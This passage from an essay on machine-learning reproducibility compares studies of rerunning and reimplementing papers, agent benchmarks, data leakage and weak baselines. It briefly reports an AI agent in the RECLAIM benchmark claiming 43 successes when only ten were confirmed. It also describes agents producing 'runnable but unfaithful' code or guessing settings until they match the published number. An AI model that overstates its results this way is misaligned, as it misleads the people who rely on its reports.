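That does not show that code makes no difference. Papers with code were reproduced more often by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points in favor of papers without code to 21 points in favor of papers with code. One of Raff's rules may also have raised the success rate of papers with code. Raff excluded any paper whose code he had seen before the attempt succeeded. Only papers with code could be excluded this way, and looking was most tempting when an attempt was going badly, so some failures may be missing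 from that group.

Readability had the strongest relationship with success. Raff measured it by the number of readings needed before the whole algorithm seemed to be implemented. All 45 papers that needed one reading were reproduced, as were 70 of the 78 that needed two or three, 33 of the 57 that needed four or five, and 14 of the 75 that needed six or more. The measure is partly circular, because someone who struggles to reproduce a paper will reread it. Ratings made by another person before the attempts began would be more convincing.

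Pseudocode is a better test of whether a description helps, because Raff could classify it by reading the paper. Papers with detailed, code-like pseudocode were reproduced most often (14 of 17), but papers with none (58 of 79) were reproduced much more often than those with a terse list of steps (23 of 57). A checklist that records only whether a paper includes pseudocode would therefore give credit to papers with terse lists, the group reproduced least often.

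Raff contacted authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Gundersen and colleagues write that the success rate rose from 63.5% to 84% after Raff contacted authors, but the 84% covers only the 26 papers with replies. The rate for all 50 was 46%, compared with 68% (139 of 205) for the other papers, presumably because Raff asked for help mainly with the difficult ones. A reply may have supplied a missing detail, but Raff suggests that it may also have motivated the person attempting the reproduction.

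All these numbers come from one person's attempts. Many of the papers presented well-known methods that other people had already explained in lecture notes, which probably raised the success rate.

### Forty hours per paper

Gundersen and colleagues used the authors' code whenever they had it. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and excluded eight of the 30 because they could not get the data or hardware. They spent up to 40 working hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22. Seven of these came with code and data, and 15 with data only.

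They defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset, so a single paper could contain dozens. An experiment succeeded if its output matched the original output exactly or led to the same conclusion. A paper was a full success if every experiment they completed succeeded, and a partial success if only some did.

| Released with the text | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Total |
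|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

At least partial success therefore came from six of seven papers with code and data (86%), but only five of 15 with data alone (33%). The gap is large, but so few papers could produce it by luck. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, measures how likely that is. Eleven of the 22 papers succeeded at least partly, and there are 705,432 ways to choose 11 papers from 22. The test counts the ways in which at least six of the seven papers with code are among the 11, then doubles the total to include equally lopsided results in the other direction:

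$$p = \frac{2\left[\binom{7}{6}\binom{15}{5} + \binom{7}{7}\binom{15}{4}\right]}{\binom{22}{11}} = \frac{2\,(21{,}021 + 1{,}365)}{705{,}432} \approx 0.06$$

This just misses the usual threshold. Counting only full successes, the comparison is five of seven against one of 15, and the evidence is much stronger:

$$p = \frac{\binom{7}{5}\binom{15}{1} + \binom{7}{6}\binom{15}{0}}{\binom{22}{6}} = \frac{315 + 7}{74{,}613} \approx 0.004$$

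There is nothing to double here, because no result in the other direction is as unlikely.

However, full success depends only on the experiments that the team completed, so it is easier to achieve when they complete fewer. One paper with code counts as a full success even though the team completed only one of its ten experiments. A paper without code counts as a partial success because the team completed all 46 of its experiments and reproduced 34.

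A fairer measure might be the share of all the experiments in a paper that were reproduced. Based on the published percentages, this share averages about 33% for the papers with code and 15% for those without. The papers with code still do better, but a reader who saw only the 86% figure would expect a much higher average.

The 86% also depends on how the team classified two papers that released their code only as compiled programs. The team counted both as data only, and neither was reproduced. If they had counted as papers with code, six of nine papers with code would have been reproduced, against five of 13 with data only, with a p-value of 0.39. The team's choice is sensible, but the 86% comes from only seven papers, so a few such choices could change the result.

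The version that Gundersen and colleagues published at AAAI in 2025 is the better one to use because it corrects two errors in the earlier preprint. The preprint gave the same totals, but its list of individual papers did not match them. The list had only one full success and put five, rather than six, of the seven papers with code in the two successful categories. The preprint also described the 33% as "five out of ten studies".

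Gundersen and colleagues recorded 20 kinds of problem and checked which were associated with failed reproductions. Data problems stood out, because no paper was successfully reproduced if the online dataset differed from the one specified in the paper (five cases) or if the authors had not described how they split their data (four cases). Problems with the code appeared harmless. For example, all four papers with unspecified random seeds were reproduced at least partly. Gundersen and colleagues concluded that it hardly matters how well authors document their code as long as they share it.

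The finding about data is plausible, but the one about code may be an artifact of the method. A reader can usually notice a fault in code only if the code was released, so most of these faults were found in papers with code, which were often reproduced anyway. A better test would compare well-documented code with badly documented code, but seven papers are not enough for that. Gundersen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to weigh the problems. It classified 91% of the papers correctly, but almost any model could do that with 20 problem types and only 22 papers to fit.

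### Why the two studies do not conflict

Raff never used the released code, so it could not have helped directly, and the comparison shows only whether authors who release code also write papers that are easier to reimplement. Raff could imagine an effect in either direction, since careful authors might do both, or authors might leave details out of the paper because readers can find them in the code. Gundersen and colleagues ran the code, so their comparison instead shows what happens when a team does not have to write a new version.

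In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an essay in The Gradient, Raff explains why the study ignored the authors' code. If nobody can obtain a result without that code, the paper may have failed to explain what made the method work.

The same distinction explains a smaller disagreement about hyperparameters. Raff found that reporting them mattered a great deal, but Gundersen and colleagues found that papers could be reproduced even when they left them out. If a paper omits the learning rate, someone reimplementing the method has to guess it, but someone with the original program can often look it up.

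Both studies tried to reproduce papers with public data by reimplementing them, and Raff succeeded with 65% while Gundersen and colleagues succeeded with 33%. Time probably explains much of the difference. Gundersen and colleagues had a 40-hour limit, which cut short the work on seven of the ten data-only papers they failed to reproduce. Raff had no such limit and reproduced one paper after four and a half years of intermittent effort. Raff suggested recording how long each success takes instead of sorting papers into reproducible and irreproducible, and *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* later took up the idea.

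The success rate for papers with code and data is not settled. Gundersen and colleagues found 86%, but they cite three other studies in which researchers ran released code and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the work they selected. The rate Gundersen and colleagues found is higher partly because they counted partial successes and wrote missing pieces of code themselves. The papers they tested were also among the most cited in AI, so many other people had probably already found problems with the code, and some authors may have fixed them.

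### One hundred papers and four agents

The RECLAIM benchmark extends the comparison to papers from 2025. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four AI agents one attempt at each of 100 NeurIPS papers, divided almost equally between their Run, Retrain and Reimplement tiers. An agent had to run an experiment itself and get a result within the tolerance. The language model that graded the attempts scored copying the number from the paper as zero.

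The strongest agent overall, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 14 of 34 papers with code, data and weights (41%), 9 of 33 with code and data (27%), and 4 of 33 without code (12%). Another agent, Muse Spark 1.2, did slightly better on the papers without code, succeeding on 5 of 33 (15%).

These rates fall in the order expected from the tiers, but not all the differences between tiers are statistically clear. Salunkhe and colleagues divided each gap by its standard error to get a score, z, which should exceed about 2 for the gap to be clear. For the strongest agent, z was 2.7 between the top and bottom tiers but only 1.2 between the top and middle. The same calculation gives about 1.5 between the middle and bottom. The evidence supports a difference between having everything and having no code, but it does not establish that weights add anything to code and data. For the other three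 agents, the top two tiers were within nine percentage points of each other.

More surprisingly, the best agent failed on 20 of the 34 papers whose authors had released everything. Some agents evaluated the wrong file, such as weights other than those that produced the published number. For seven papers, a setting in the released configuration or model description differed from the one in the paper. In another 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but its result still fell outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether these failures were due to agents' mistakes, chance, or errors in the papers, because no person tried to reproduce the same results on the same machines.

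The rates are also weak evidence of how well the best AI systems available in 2026 would do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. They also gave every model the same minimal scaffold, the software that lets a language model run commands and read their output, so that no model would have an advantage. A different scaffold can greatly change the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the same version of GPT-5.4 solved 51% of tasks with one scaffold and 95% with another.

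### Near-perfect scores on papers that already work

Nadgir and colleagues studied CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent reruns a paper's code and answers questions about the output. In the hardest version, the agent gets the code, data and README, but no container or command for running the code. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. Scores were almost as high on 19 tasks drawn mainly from other fields, such as physics and engineering.

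CORE-Bench consists of papers from Code Ocean, a service that hosts code together with the environment it needs, and its creators kept only those they could rerun themselves. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a clear selection bias toward projects that are already reproducible. The scores show that agents can now rerun nearly any paper in this collection, but not how many papers in general would rerun, so they don't contradict the 41% from RECLAIM.

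Two projects in the summer of 2026 covered a broader range of work, both using papers from ICML. SAI, a company that uses AI agents to review research, audited all 168 papers that the conference had chosen for oral presentation, fewer than 1% of its submissions. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), reported that 104 of them had open code and that SAI completed 105 full reproductions. More than 40% of the claims held up in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same two counts but takes them out of the 92 papers that had at least five claims SAI could check. The eight papers above 80% are about 8% of 105 or 9% of 92.

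The causes included missing files, broken dependencies and output that did not match the paper. Four papers relied on models that were no longer available. Reviewers had ranked these papers highest, so a high ranking evidently does not ensure that a paper's files are complete.

The other project was Hugging Face's challenge to reproduce the conference's papers with coding agents. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers and published 6,816 logs. The automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim it examined in 12% (266 papers). It found at least one false or disputed claim in 23%.

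These percentages are a rough guide, since participants picked their own papers and often tested claims on a smaller scale than the original authors had. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and further review overturned some of the supposed refutations. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) told participants that its staff would read the logs themselves before awarding prizes. Abid reports that missing artifacts were one of the main reasons many attempts were inconclusive. This fits the idea that releasing more helps, but does not measure how much.

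Released code often covers only part of a paper. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to inspect 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. They found code for 87, but the agent located the code behind every result it traced for only eight of them. The agent may have missed some code, although 11 researchers who reviewed a sample of its complaints judged fewer than 2% to be wrong. Most availability-based schemes would count all 87 papers as having code. If most of these releases are incomplete, comparing papers with and without code will underestimate the value of a complete release.

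### Other differences between the papers

All of these comparisons are between different groups of papers, and papers that release more may be easier to reproduce for other reasons.

Reproduction rates also differ by subject. Raff reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning but none of the ten on Bayesian methods or fairness. Raff was not an expert in every field and warns against generalizing from these results. If researchers in some fields release more code and also work on methods that are easier to rebuild, released code will appear to help even if nobody uses it.

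Reproduction rates also vary with difficulty. Raff reproduced 80% of the papers whose methods took 500 lines of code or fewer, 47% of those that took more than 1,500, and none of the ten that needed a computer cluster. In RECLAIM, the agents reproduced one result in 48 attempts at the papers with the largest computing budgets, although they used 6% of the computing time available to them. Papers with released weights often need only a short evaluation, while those without usually need a full training run, so the tiers differ in how much work reproduction takes as well as in what the authors shared.

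A paper's authors may matter most. A group that tests its code on a second machine before releasing it has probably also checked its tables. Raff recalls some authors whose work could almost always be reproduced and others whose work regularly could not, though both released their code. None of the studies adjusts for differences between authors.

The best remedy would be to give randomly chosen teams a paper with its code and the other teams the same paper without it. The paper's subject, difficulty and authors would then be the same for both groups. Salunkhe and colleagues mention AutoExperiment, a benchmark that does something similar by hiding up to five functions in the working code of four papers.

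Among the studies here, Nadgir and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. When agents on CORE-Bench had trouble with the original code, some repaired it and others wrote their own. Repairs succeeded 95% of the time and rewrites 68%. The gap was almost the same on the 26 papers where agents had tried both, so differences in the papers' difficulty do not explain it. But the agents chose their approach, and a weaker agent may be quicker to abandon code that a stronger one could fix. The 27-point gap is therefore probably larger than the benefit of the code alone.

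### Whether agents can make up for missing code

If an agent could write a faithful program from any paper's text, releasing code would matter less. So far, agents have most clearly saved time when used on existing code. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized trial in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long. Five of the 25 attempts without an agent reached the three-hour limit. None of the 25 attempts with an agent did, and in 19 of them the agent needed no help. Participants found the agent most useful for setting up the computing environment and running code. The trial measured speed and did not check whether the results were correct.

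Reproduction from a paper's text alone appears to succeed much more often in some studies than in RECLAIM. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), an agent worked on four papers without the original code, in 12 separate runs, and matched all 158 of the results it set out to obtain. However, the agent chose which results to pursue and what would count as a match, and both varied between runs on the same paper. Three of the four papers also date from 2016 and 2017 and describe methods now widely used. The model's training data very probably included code for them, which would not be true of a new paper.

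Another system, ReproAgent, scored 73.7 out of 100 on a test of writing code for 20 ICML papers. The test grades how well the code implements the paper, not whether it produces the published results, so the score is not a reproduction rate. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger as "runnable but unfaithful" code, which may run without errors and give plausible numbers even though the agent has replaced the paper's training procedure with a standard one.

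In RECLAIM, the most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of the 400 attempts, 38 of them on papers without code. The agents also judged their own work poorly. One claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only ten of its attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, and the grader confirmed 27.

Agents have nonetheless made attempts very cheap, at an average of about $12 each in RECLAIM, including computing time. Across all four agents, 13 of 132 attempts without code succeeded. If those attempts cost about the average, each success took roughly ten attempts and $120. Paying a person to work on the paper for a 40-hour week would cost far more. But each attempt covered only one result, from the smallest experiment that supports the paper's main claim. For the ICML orals, 机器之心 reports a median cost of about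 $8,900 for a full reproduction, and more than $100,000 for 17 of the papers.

When the text leaves out a setting, an agent has to guess it, and one that knows the published number can keep guessing until it gets a match. Someone then has to check that the choices were reasonable, which may take longer than the attempt itself. If the choices were reasonable, the success has the usual advantage of a reimplementation over a rerun. A failure is hardly evidence against a paper, since even the best agent in RECLAIM failed on 28 of the 33 papers without code.

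## Why a high level does not show that a result is sound

A successful rerun shows that a paper's files produce its published numbers. The numbers can still be misleading, as they were in the invented paper with duplicated images, and the authors may not know it. Researchers who examined papers with complete code and data have found several causes, of which data leakage is the best documented.

### Leakage in papers that shared everything

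Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. By its latest update, in May 2024, the list on their project's website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

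These totals count only known cases, so they are a poor measure of how common leakage is. One review of legal research supplied 156 of the 648 papers, while fields that nobody has reviewed supplied none. Most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they will have missed errors visible only in the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of leakage, which fall into three groups:

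- The training and test data are not properly separated, for instance because the same example is in both.
- The model uses information it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test data do not match the cases that the claim is about. A study of tissue images claimed to predict mutations in new patients, but its test set contained other images of the patients in its training set.

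They also use "reproducible" more strictly than most authors, applying it to a finding only if its code and data are available and the analysis is correct. Their "reproducibility crisis" is therefore mainly about soundness.

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage matters. Several teams had reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan started with 124 papers and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete code and data. All 12 were therefore R4 in the 2021 numbering.

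Four of the 12 papers contained errors, and they were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. One team filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Each missing value was estimated from the known ones, so information from the test set could end up in the training set. Two other teams wrongly reused a dataset in which missing values had already been filled in. The fourth team used proxies for the outcome as features in its model.

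Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the analyses. In three of the papers, the complex models no longer did better than logistic regression. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. A blog post about an early version of the work, *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), adds that the corrected models could not beat a rule that predicts war wherever there was war the year before.

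An availability-based scheme would give all 12 papers the same level, although the main findings of four of them did not hold up. All four had appeared in leading political science journals. According to the project's website, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers.

### Code that does not match the paper

Rerunning a paper's code can also produce a result for a different method from the one the paper describes. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 mismatches between papers and code, from 72 papers, using complaints users posted on GitHub and published reproduction reports. They excluded ordinary bugs and settings that a user can easily change. In 55% of the cases, the code did something different from what the paper described. In the rest, either the code lacked a step described in the paper or the paper omitted an important step in the code.

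In one example, the paper describes a network that adjusts a feature $f$ using a multiplier $\sigma$ and an offset $\mu$, which it computes from other inputs:

$$f_{\text{new}} = \sigma f + \mu$$

The code first maps both $\sigma$ and $\mu$ into the range between 0 and 1, so its network can only scale a feature down and add a small positive number. The network described in the paper could also double a feature, reverse its sign or lower it by any amount. Rerunning the code would give the same score every time, but someone would have to train the paper's network to find out how well it works.

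Mismatches like this do not necessarily change a paper's conclusion. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that many have innocent causes, such as a description simplified for readability or code that the authors updated after writing the paper. Some of the repositories were also other people's versions of the method. But word2vec shows that a mismatch can go undocumented for years in widely used code.

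It is hard to say how common these mismatches are, because the 92 are only those that somebody noticed and reported. For 20 papers on language and vision, Baumgärtner and Gurevych added mismatches that three language models had found and a person had confirmed, which brought the total for those papers to 129, more than six per paper. Each of these papers already had at least one known mismatch, so the average for all papers is probably lower.

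They also tested whether a language model could do the checking alone. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of the 92 mismatches. Stronger models have come out since, so that figure is probably too low for current systems. The models had the most trouble when the code contained an important step that the paper left out. Any program contains many details that a paper doesn't need to mention, so the model has to identify which omissions matter.

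### Improvements over weak baselines

Authors usually claim that a new method is better than existing ones, so the evidence depends as much on the baselines as on the method. Yet authors often leave out the baselines' code and settings. Shehzad, Breuer and colleagues (2025), in *We share our code online*, examined 65 papers from three years of one leading conference on recommender systems, the programs that suggest products, films or songs to users. About two thirds included the code for the proposed model, but only eight included the code for the baselines, and none explained exactly how the authors had chosen the baselines' hyperparameters. Readers of most of these papers could at best rerun the new method, but could not check the comparison.

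Another study by some of the same researchers suggests that this trust is often misplaced. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined systems that try to infer what a user wants from a visit to a website. They selected 13 recent papers from top conferences and journals and managed to run the code for five. They then carefully tuned several traditional methods on the same data. Each of the five new models performed worse than at least one of these methods.

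One of the five was a neural network called DGCF. The table compares its published results with those of three simpler methods. ItemKNN recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, EASE is a linear model with a single hyperparameter, and RP³β uses short random walks along the links between users and items. The figures show recall, the share of a user's held-back items that appear among 20 recommendations.

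| Method | Gowalla | Yelp 2018 | Amazon Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 0.156 | 0.064 | 0.056 |
| EASE | 0.163 | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| RP³β | 0.183 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| DGCF, as published | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.039 |

On Amazon Book, even ItemKNN has a recall 44% higher than DGCF's. The team behind DGCF had compared it with five other methods, but three of these used settings from the team's own earlier paper, which had left an important hyperparameter untuned. (The released settings for DGCF itself gave scores far below the published ones, though settings from another team roughly restored them.)

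Releasing the baselines' code would not have solved this problem, since a rerun would have returned the same weak scores. The released data was more useful because it included the DGCF team's exact split into training and test data, so anyone could run a simple method on that split and compare the result with the table in the paper. A release of only the text and data would have been enough for this comparison.

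Weak baselines can accumulate until a whole line of research appears to advance when it does not. In *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers*, Ferrari Dacrema, Benigni and Ferro (2025) studied ten papers on graph-based recommenders, most of them from one conference. Nine had public artifacts, but when the researchers ran the code, they reproduced slightly less than half of the results, even though they counted a result as reproduced if at least one metric was within 2% of the published value. They concluded that the state of the art on the Amazon Book dataset had become significantly worse, although the papers gave an impression of steady improvement by comparing new methods with other recent and complex ones.

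### Lucky runs and selective reporting

Authors may train a model ten times, report the best run and release its random seed. Anyone can then reproduce the score exactly, but nothing in the release need mention the other nine runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Coakley and Gundersen measured a standard deviation of 0.17 points for one image classifier, so picking the best of ten runs would raise its reported accuracy by about

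$$1.54 \times 0.17 \approx 0.26 \text{ points}$$

The best of 100 runs would gain 0.43 points, almost as much as the improvement claimed in the invented paper. Reporting only the best run could therefore make a new method appear to beat the baseline when it is no better. Hicsonmez and colleagues suspect that picking the best of several training attempts explains some results that nobody else has managed to reproduce.

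Authors can also select among datasets, metrics or hypotheses. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues list 41 decisions in the design of an experiment that can lead to a false conclusion. They include choosing the analysis after seeing which one gives a significant result, and presenting a pattern found by accident as if the authors had predicted it. Suppose someone tests a useless method on 20 independent datasets, each with a 5% chance of a falsely significant result. The chance of at least one is

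$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A paper about that one dataset could come with the code, data, environment and weights, and would pass any rerun.

Luck can mislead authors even when they have not selected their results, particularly when the test set is small. In one of the 12 civil-war papers, Blair and Sambanis reported an AUC of 0.85 for their model and presented it as better than four alternatives. The test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than any of the alternatives. The Blair and Sambanis paper was not one of the four with leakage, so a reader who checked only for leakage would have missed this weakness. Nine of the 12 papers included neither significance tests for their comparisons nor estimates of uncertainty.

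Authors can inflate a score by repeatedly checking it on the test set. In some of the recommender papers, the released code used the test set instead of a validation set to decide when to stop training. Ferrari Dacrema, Benigni and Ferro corrected this code before running it because, they argue, repeating an experiment with known errors has little scientific value. They note that papers often report the best number of epochs without explaining where it came from, so readers need the code to find this error.

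### Conclusions broader than the experiment

An experiment can be free of all these faults and still not support its authors' conclusions. At best, it shows that one method beat another with a particular dataset, metric and procedure. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) observes that many papers claim a significant improvement over the state of the art without stating those limits.

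Someone who had tested DGCF only on Gowalla, a dataset from a location-sharing service, could have correctly reported that it beat ItemKNN by 0.179 to 0.156, but would have been wrong to recommend it to a bookshop. *Methodological Issues in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2020) lists generalizing from a few experiments among the causes of "phantom progress".

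In medicine, the gap between the test data and the claim can be harder to see. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study in which models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital failed to generalize to images from another, because the two hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. They also describe an autism study that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. If the first hospital released all its images and code, a reader could rerun the experiment but would not learn how well the model works at other hospitals. Releasing the trained weights would help more, because a second hospital could test the model on its own patients.

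### Is rerunning worth the trouble?

Most of these faults would recur in a rerun, which fits Drummond's 2009 argument for varying an experiment instead of repeating it. Drummond thought a rerun could do little more than catch fraud, and did not believe fraud was common enough to justify the effort.

In a later article, *Reproducible Research: a minority opinion*, Drummond compared rerunning with two stronger tests. One is to repeat the experiment on a fresh sample from the same source, which checks whether the first result was luck. The other is to change the experiment deliberately, which checks how far the result extends. Drummond thought only the second had any real claim to be a gold standard in science, and that rerunning was too weak even as a minimum standard.

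In the same article, Drummond opposed compulsory code submission. Many papers attract few citations or none, so Drummond expected most submitted code to go unused while creating more work for authors, reviewers and whoever maintained the collection. Drummond also argued that checking whether colleagues had done what they claimed would damage trust between them. Drummond had no measurements to support these claims and acknowledged that they appealed to intuition, but said the other side had argued in the same way.

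Peng answered an earlier version of this argument in a 2012 blog post, *Reproducible Research: With Us or Against Us?*, which more or less agreed with all of Drummond's objections but drew the opposite conclusion. Discover's *Is Reproducibility Really Central to Science?*, written by another early advocate of open research, found Drummond's later article not wholly convincing but said it made some good points.

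A stronger reply is that researchers find many errors through open code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that code that runs may still contain mistakes, but argue that other researchers will find the mistakes more easily if they do not first have to get the code working.

The civil-war papers support both sides. A plain rerun would have returned the inflated scores, as Drummond would expect, and Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors only by changing the analysis. But they could make the right change only because they had the original code and data. A team with only the text could have built new models, found no advantage over logistic regression, and been unable to tell whether the mistake was its own. Collecting new data would also have been slow, because civil wars are rare.

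Drummond also underrates what can be learned from a rerun that does not match the published result. When Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach ran the released scripts for KGIN, another of the five recommenders, its recall on a music dataset was more than twice as high as in the paper. The discrepancy led them to inspect the published split, where they found leakage affecting 17,290 of the 23,566 users (73%). After they removed the duplicates and made a new split, several traditional methods did better than KGIN.

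The argument for requiring code is weaker when a paper's flaw is a poor baseline or an overly broad conclusion. Released data revealed DGCF's weak comparison, and only images from a second hospital could have revealed the problem with the pneumonia models.

Drummond is probably right that most released code will go unread, but nobody can tell in advance which papers will matter. According to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, an oncology paper published in *Nature* in 2020 had collected more than 600 citations before anyone discovered leakage in it. Checking has also become cheaper since Drummond wrote, because an AI agent can now attempt to reproduce a result for a few dollars. Still, nobody seems to have compared the hours researchers spend preparing and checking code with the errors they find. Kapoor and Narayanan cannot say whether leakage is rarer in papers with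 open code, because they examined only civil-war papers whose code was open.

Many researchers already combine the two approaches. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) analyzed the 51 papers that the field's main conference accepted for its reproducibility track between 2020 and 2025. These papers often extended the original experiment with more models or other evaluation methods, which is closer to what Drummond wanted than a strict repeat. However, they used a limited set of datasets, algorithms and procedures, so they varied the experiments less than they could have.

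### Sound work at a low level

A paper with few artifacts can be sound. The best-known argument about such a paper concerns a system for reading mammograms, which McKinney and colleagues from Google and several medical institutions presented in *Nature* in January 2020. They reported that it made fewer mistakes than the doctors who had originally read the images. False positives fell by 5.7 percentage points in the American data and 1.2 in the British data, and false negatives fell by 9.4 and 2.7 points, respectively. The team did not release its code or the trained model.

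Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected in the same journal that October. They pointed out the missing hyperparameters and argued that the lack of code undermined the paper's scientific value. They said that patients' privacy was no reason to withhold code, and that a team unable to share medical images could still publish the model's predictions and the correct labels so that others could check the statistics.

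McKinney and colleagues replied that they too valued transparency, and they published further details of their method. They said that their code depended heavily on Google's internal tools, but that other researchers could build most of its components from public software. Researchers could apply for access to the British images, which made up the largest dataset, but the team was not free to share the American ones. They kept the model private because it was unclear who would be liable if someone used it on patients without proper safeguards, and because an attacker might be able to extract information about the training data from the weights.

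The two sides were partly answering different questions. Haibe-Kains and colleagues showed that outsiders could not check the result, which is not evidence that it was wrong. The Google team gave reasons for withholding its files, some of them good, but they do not make the result more likely to be right. The concerns about privacy and liability apply much more to the weights than to the training code or a list of predictions with the patients' identities removed, so Haibe-Kains and colleagues had the better argument about releasing the code and predictions.

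The paper itself gave evidence that the system worked. The team had tested it on women from two countries, and a version trained only on British images still did better than the American doctors. That is some protection against the problem with the pneumonia models. But readers had to trust that the team had kept its training and test data apart, and the civil-war papers show that a failure to do so can be impossible to see in the text.

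Outsiders could test such a system without any public release, for instance by running it on mammograms the developers have never seen. Similarly, the organizers of machine-learning contests keep the test data secret and compute the scores, so a score can be trustworthy even if the contestant's code stays private. But the score only shows how well the whole submission performed. If the submission used undisclosed tricks of the kind Hicsonmez and colleagues describe, the score overstates what the proposed method achieved.

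Outside testing is also the more practical check when an experiment needs very expensive hardware. A team that trained a model on thousands of chips could release everything and reach the top of any scale, but almost nobody could afford to repeat the training. There would be better evidence that a lower-ranked paper's model works if an independent group had tested it on new data.

### When authors aim for a level

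If journals and conferences reward a high level, authors have a reason to reach it with as little work as possible. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. The crudest example is a repository that contains only a promise of code.

The recommender papers may be a subtler case. Their authors often shared the code for the proposed model, which a reviewer would look for, but seldom the code for the baselines. They may have left the baselines out innocently, because these were usually other people's work and they saw no need to publish it again. But a rule based only on whether code is available gives them no reason to share more. The journal *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* has changed its policy for this reason. *ACM TORS Raises the Bar* explains that readers need the whole evaluation, including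 the baselines and how the authors tuned them, because the claim is normally that one method is better than another.

Asking for more files can make a paper easier to rerun but harder to understand. Ferrari Dacrema, Benigni and Ferro warn that the code for a full set of experiments can be very long, and that without good organization and documentation a reader may struggle to find where it departs from the paper. Authors who care mainly about the level could upload everything without organizing it.

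Levels could also affect reviewers. In the 2018 article, Drummond predicted that reviewers short of time would pay less attention to a paper's content and more to whether its code and data were in the correct form. In a follow-up, *Is the drive for reproducible science having a detrimental effect* (2019), Drummond also raised the concern that the movement wants reviewers to give less weight to novelty, which would change what gets published. Neither article offers measurements. In the audit of defect-prediction studies, the number of reporting faults in a paper was almost unrelated to the number of design faults, so pressing authors to document more would not necessarily lead them to design better experiments.

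Journals could instead ask for evidence that bears more directly on soundness. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question "model info sheet" that requires authors to argue that their test data stayed separate, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set represents the cases they make claims about. Kapoor and Narayanan applied the sheet to the four faulty civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed the leakage in each. This was a fairly easy test because they already knew what the errors were. Authors could also answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and readers need the paper's code, data and computing environment to verify the answers.

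## Schemes based on what was repeated rather than what was released

Some schemes classify the test that a result has passed, according to what the second team kept the same and what it changed. Gundersen's outcome, analysis and interpretation reproducibility is one example. Several schemes from medicine and machine learning also take this approach, but they often give the same test different names. Availability levels do not record such tests, so a paper keeps the same level whether other teams have confirmed its result, failed to confirm it, or never tried.

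### The numbers and the conclusion

Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, tried to end the quarrel over "reproducibility" and "replicability" by using one noun with three adjectives. Plesser gives their definitions:

- **Methods reproducibility:** the authors provide enough detail about their procedures and data for someone else to repeat the procedures exactly.
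- **Results reproducibility:** an independent study gets the same results with procedures matched as closely as possible to the original ones.
- **Inferential reproducibility:** researchers draw the same conclusion from an independent replication or from a reanalysis of the original study.

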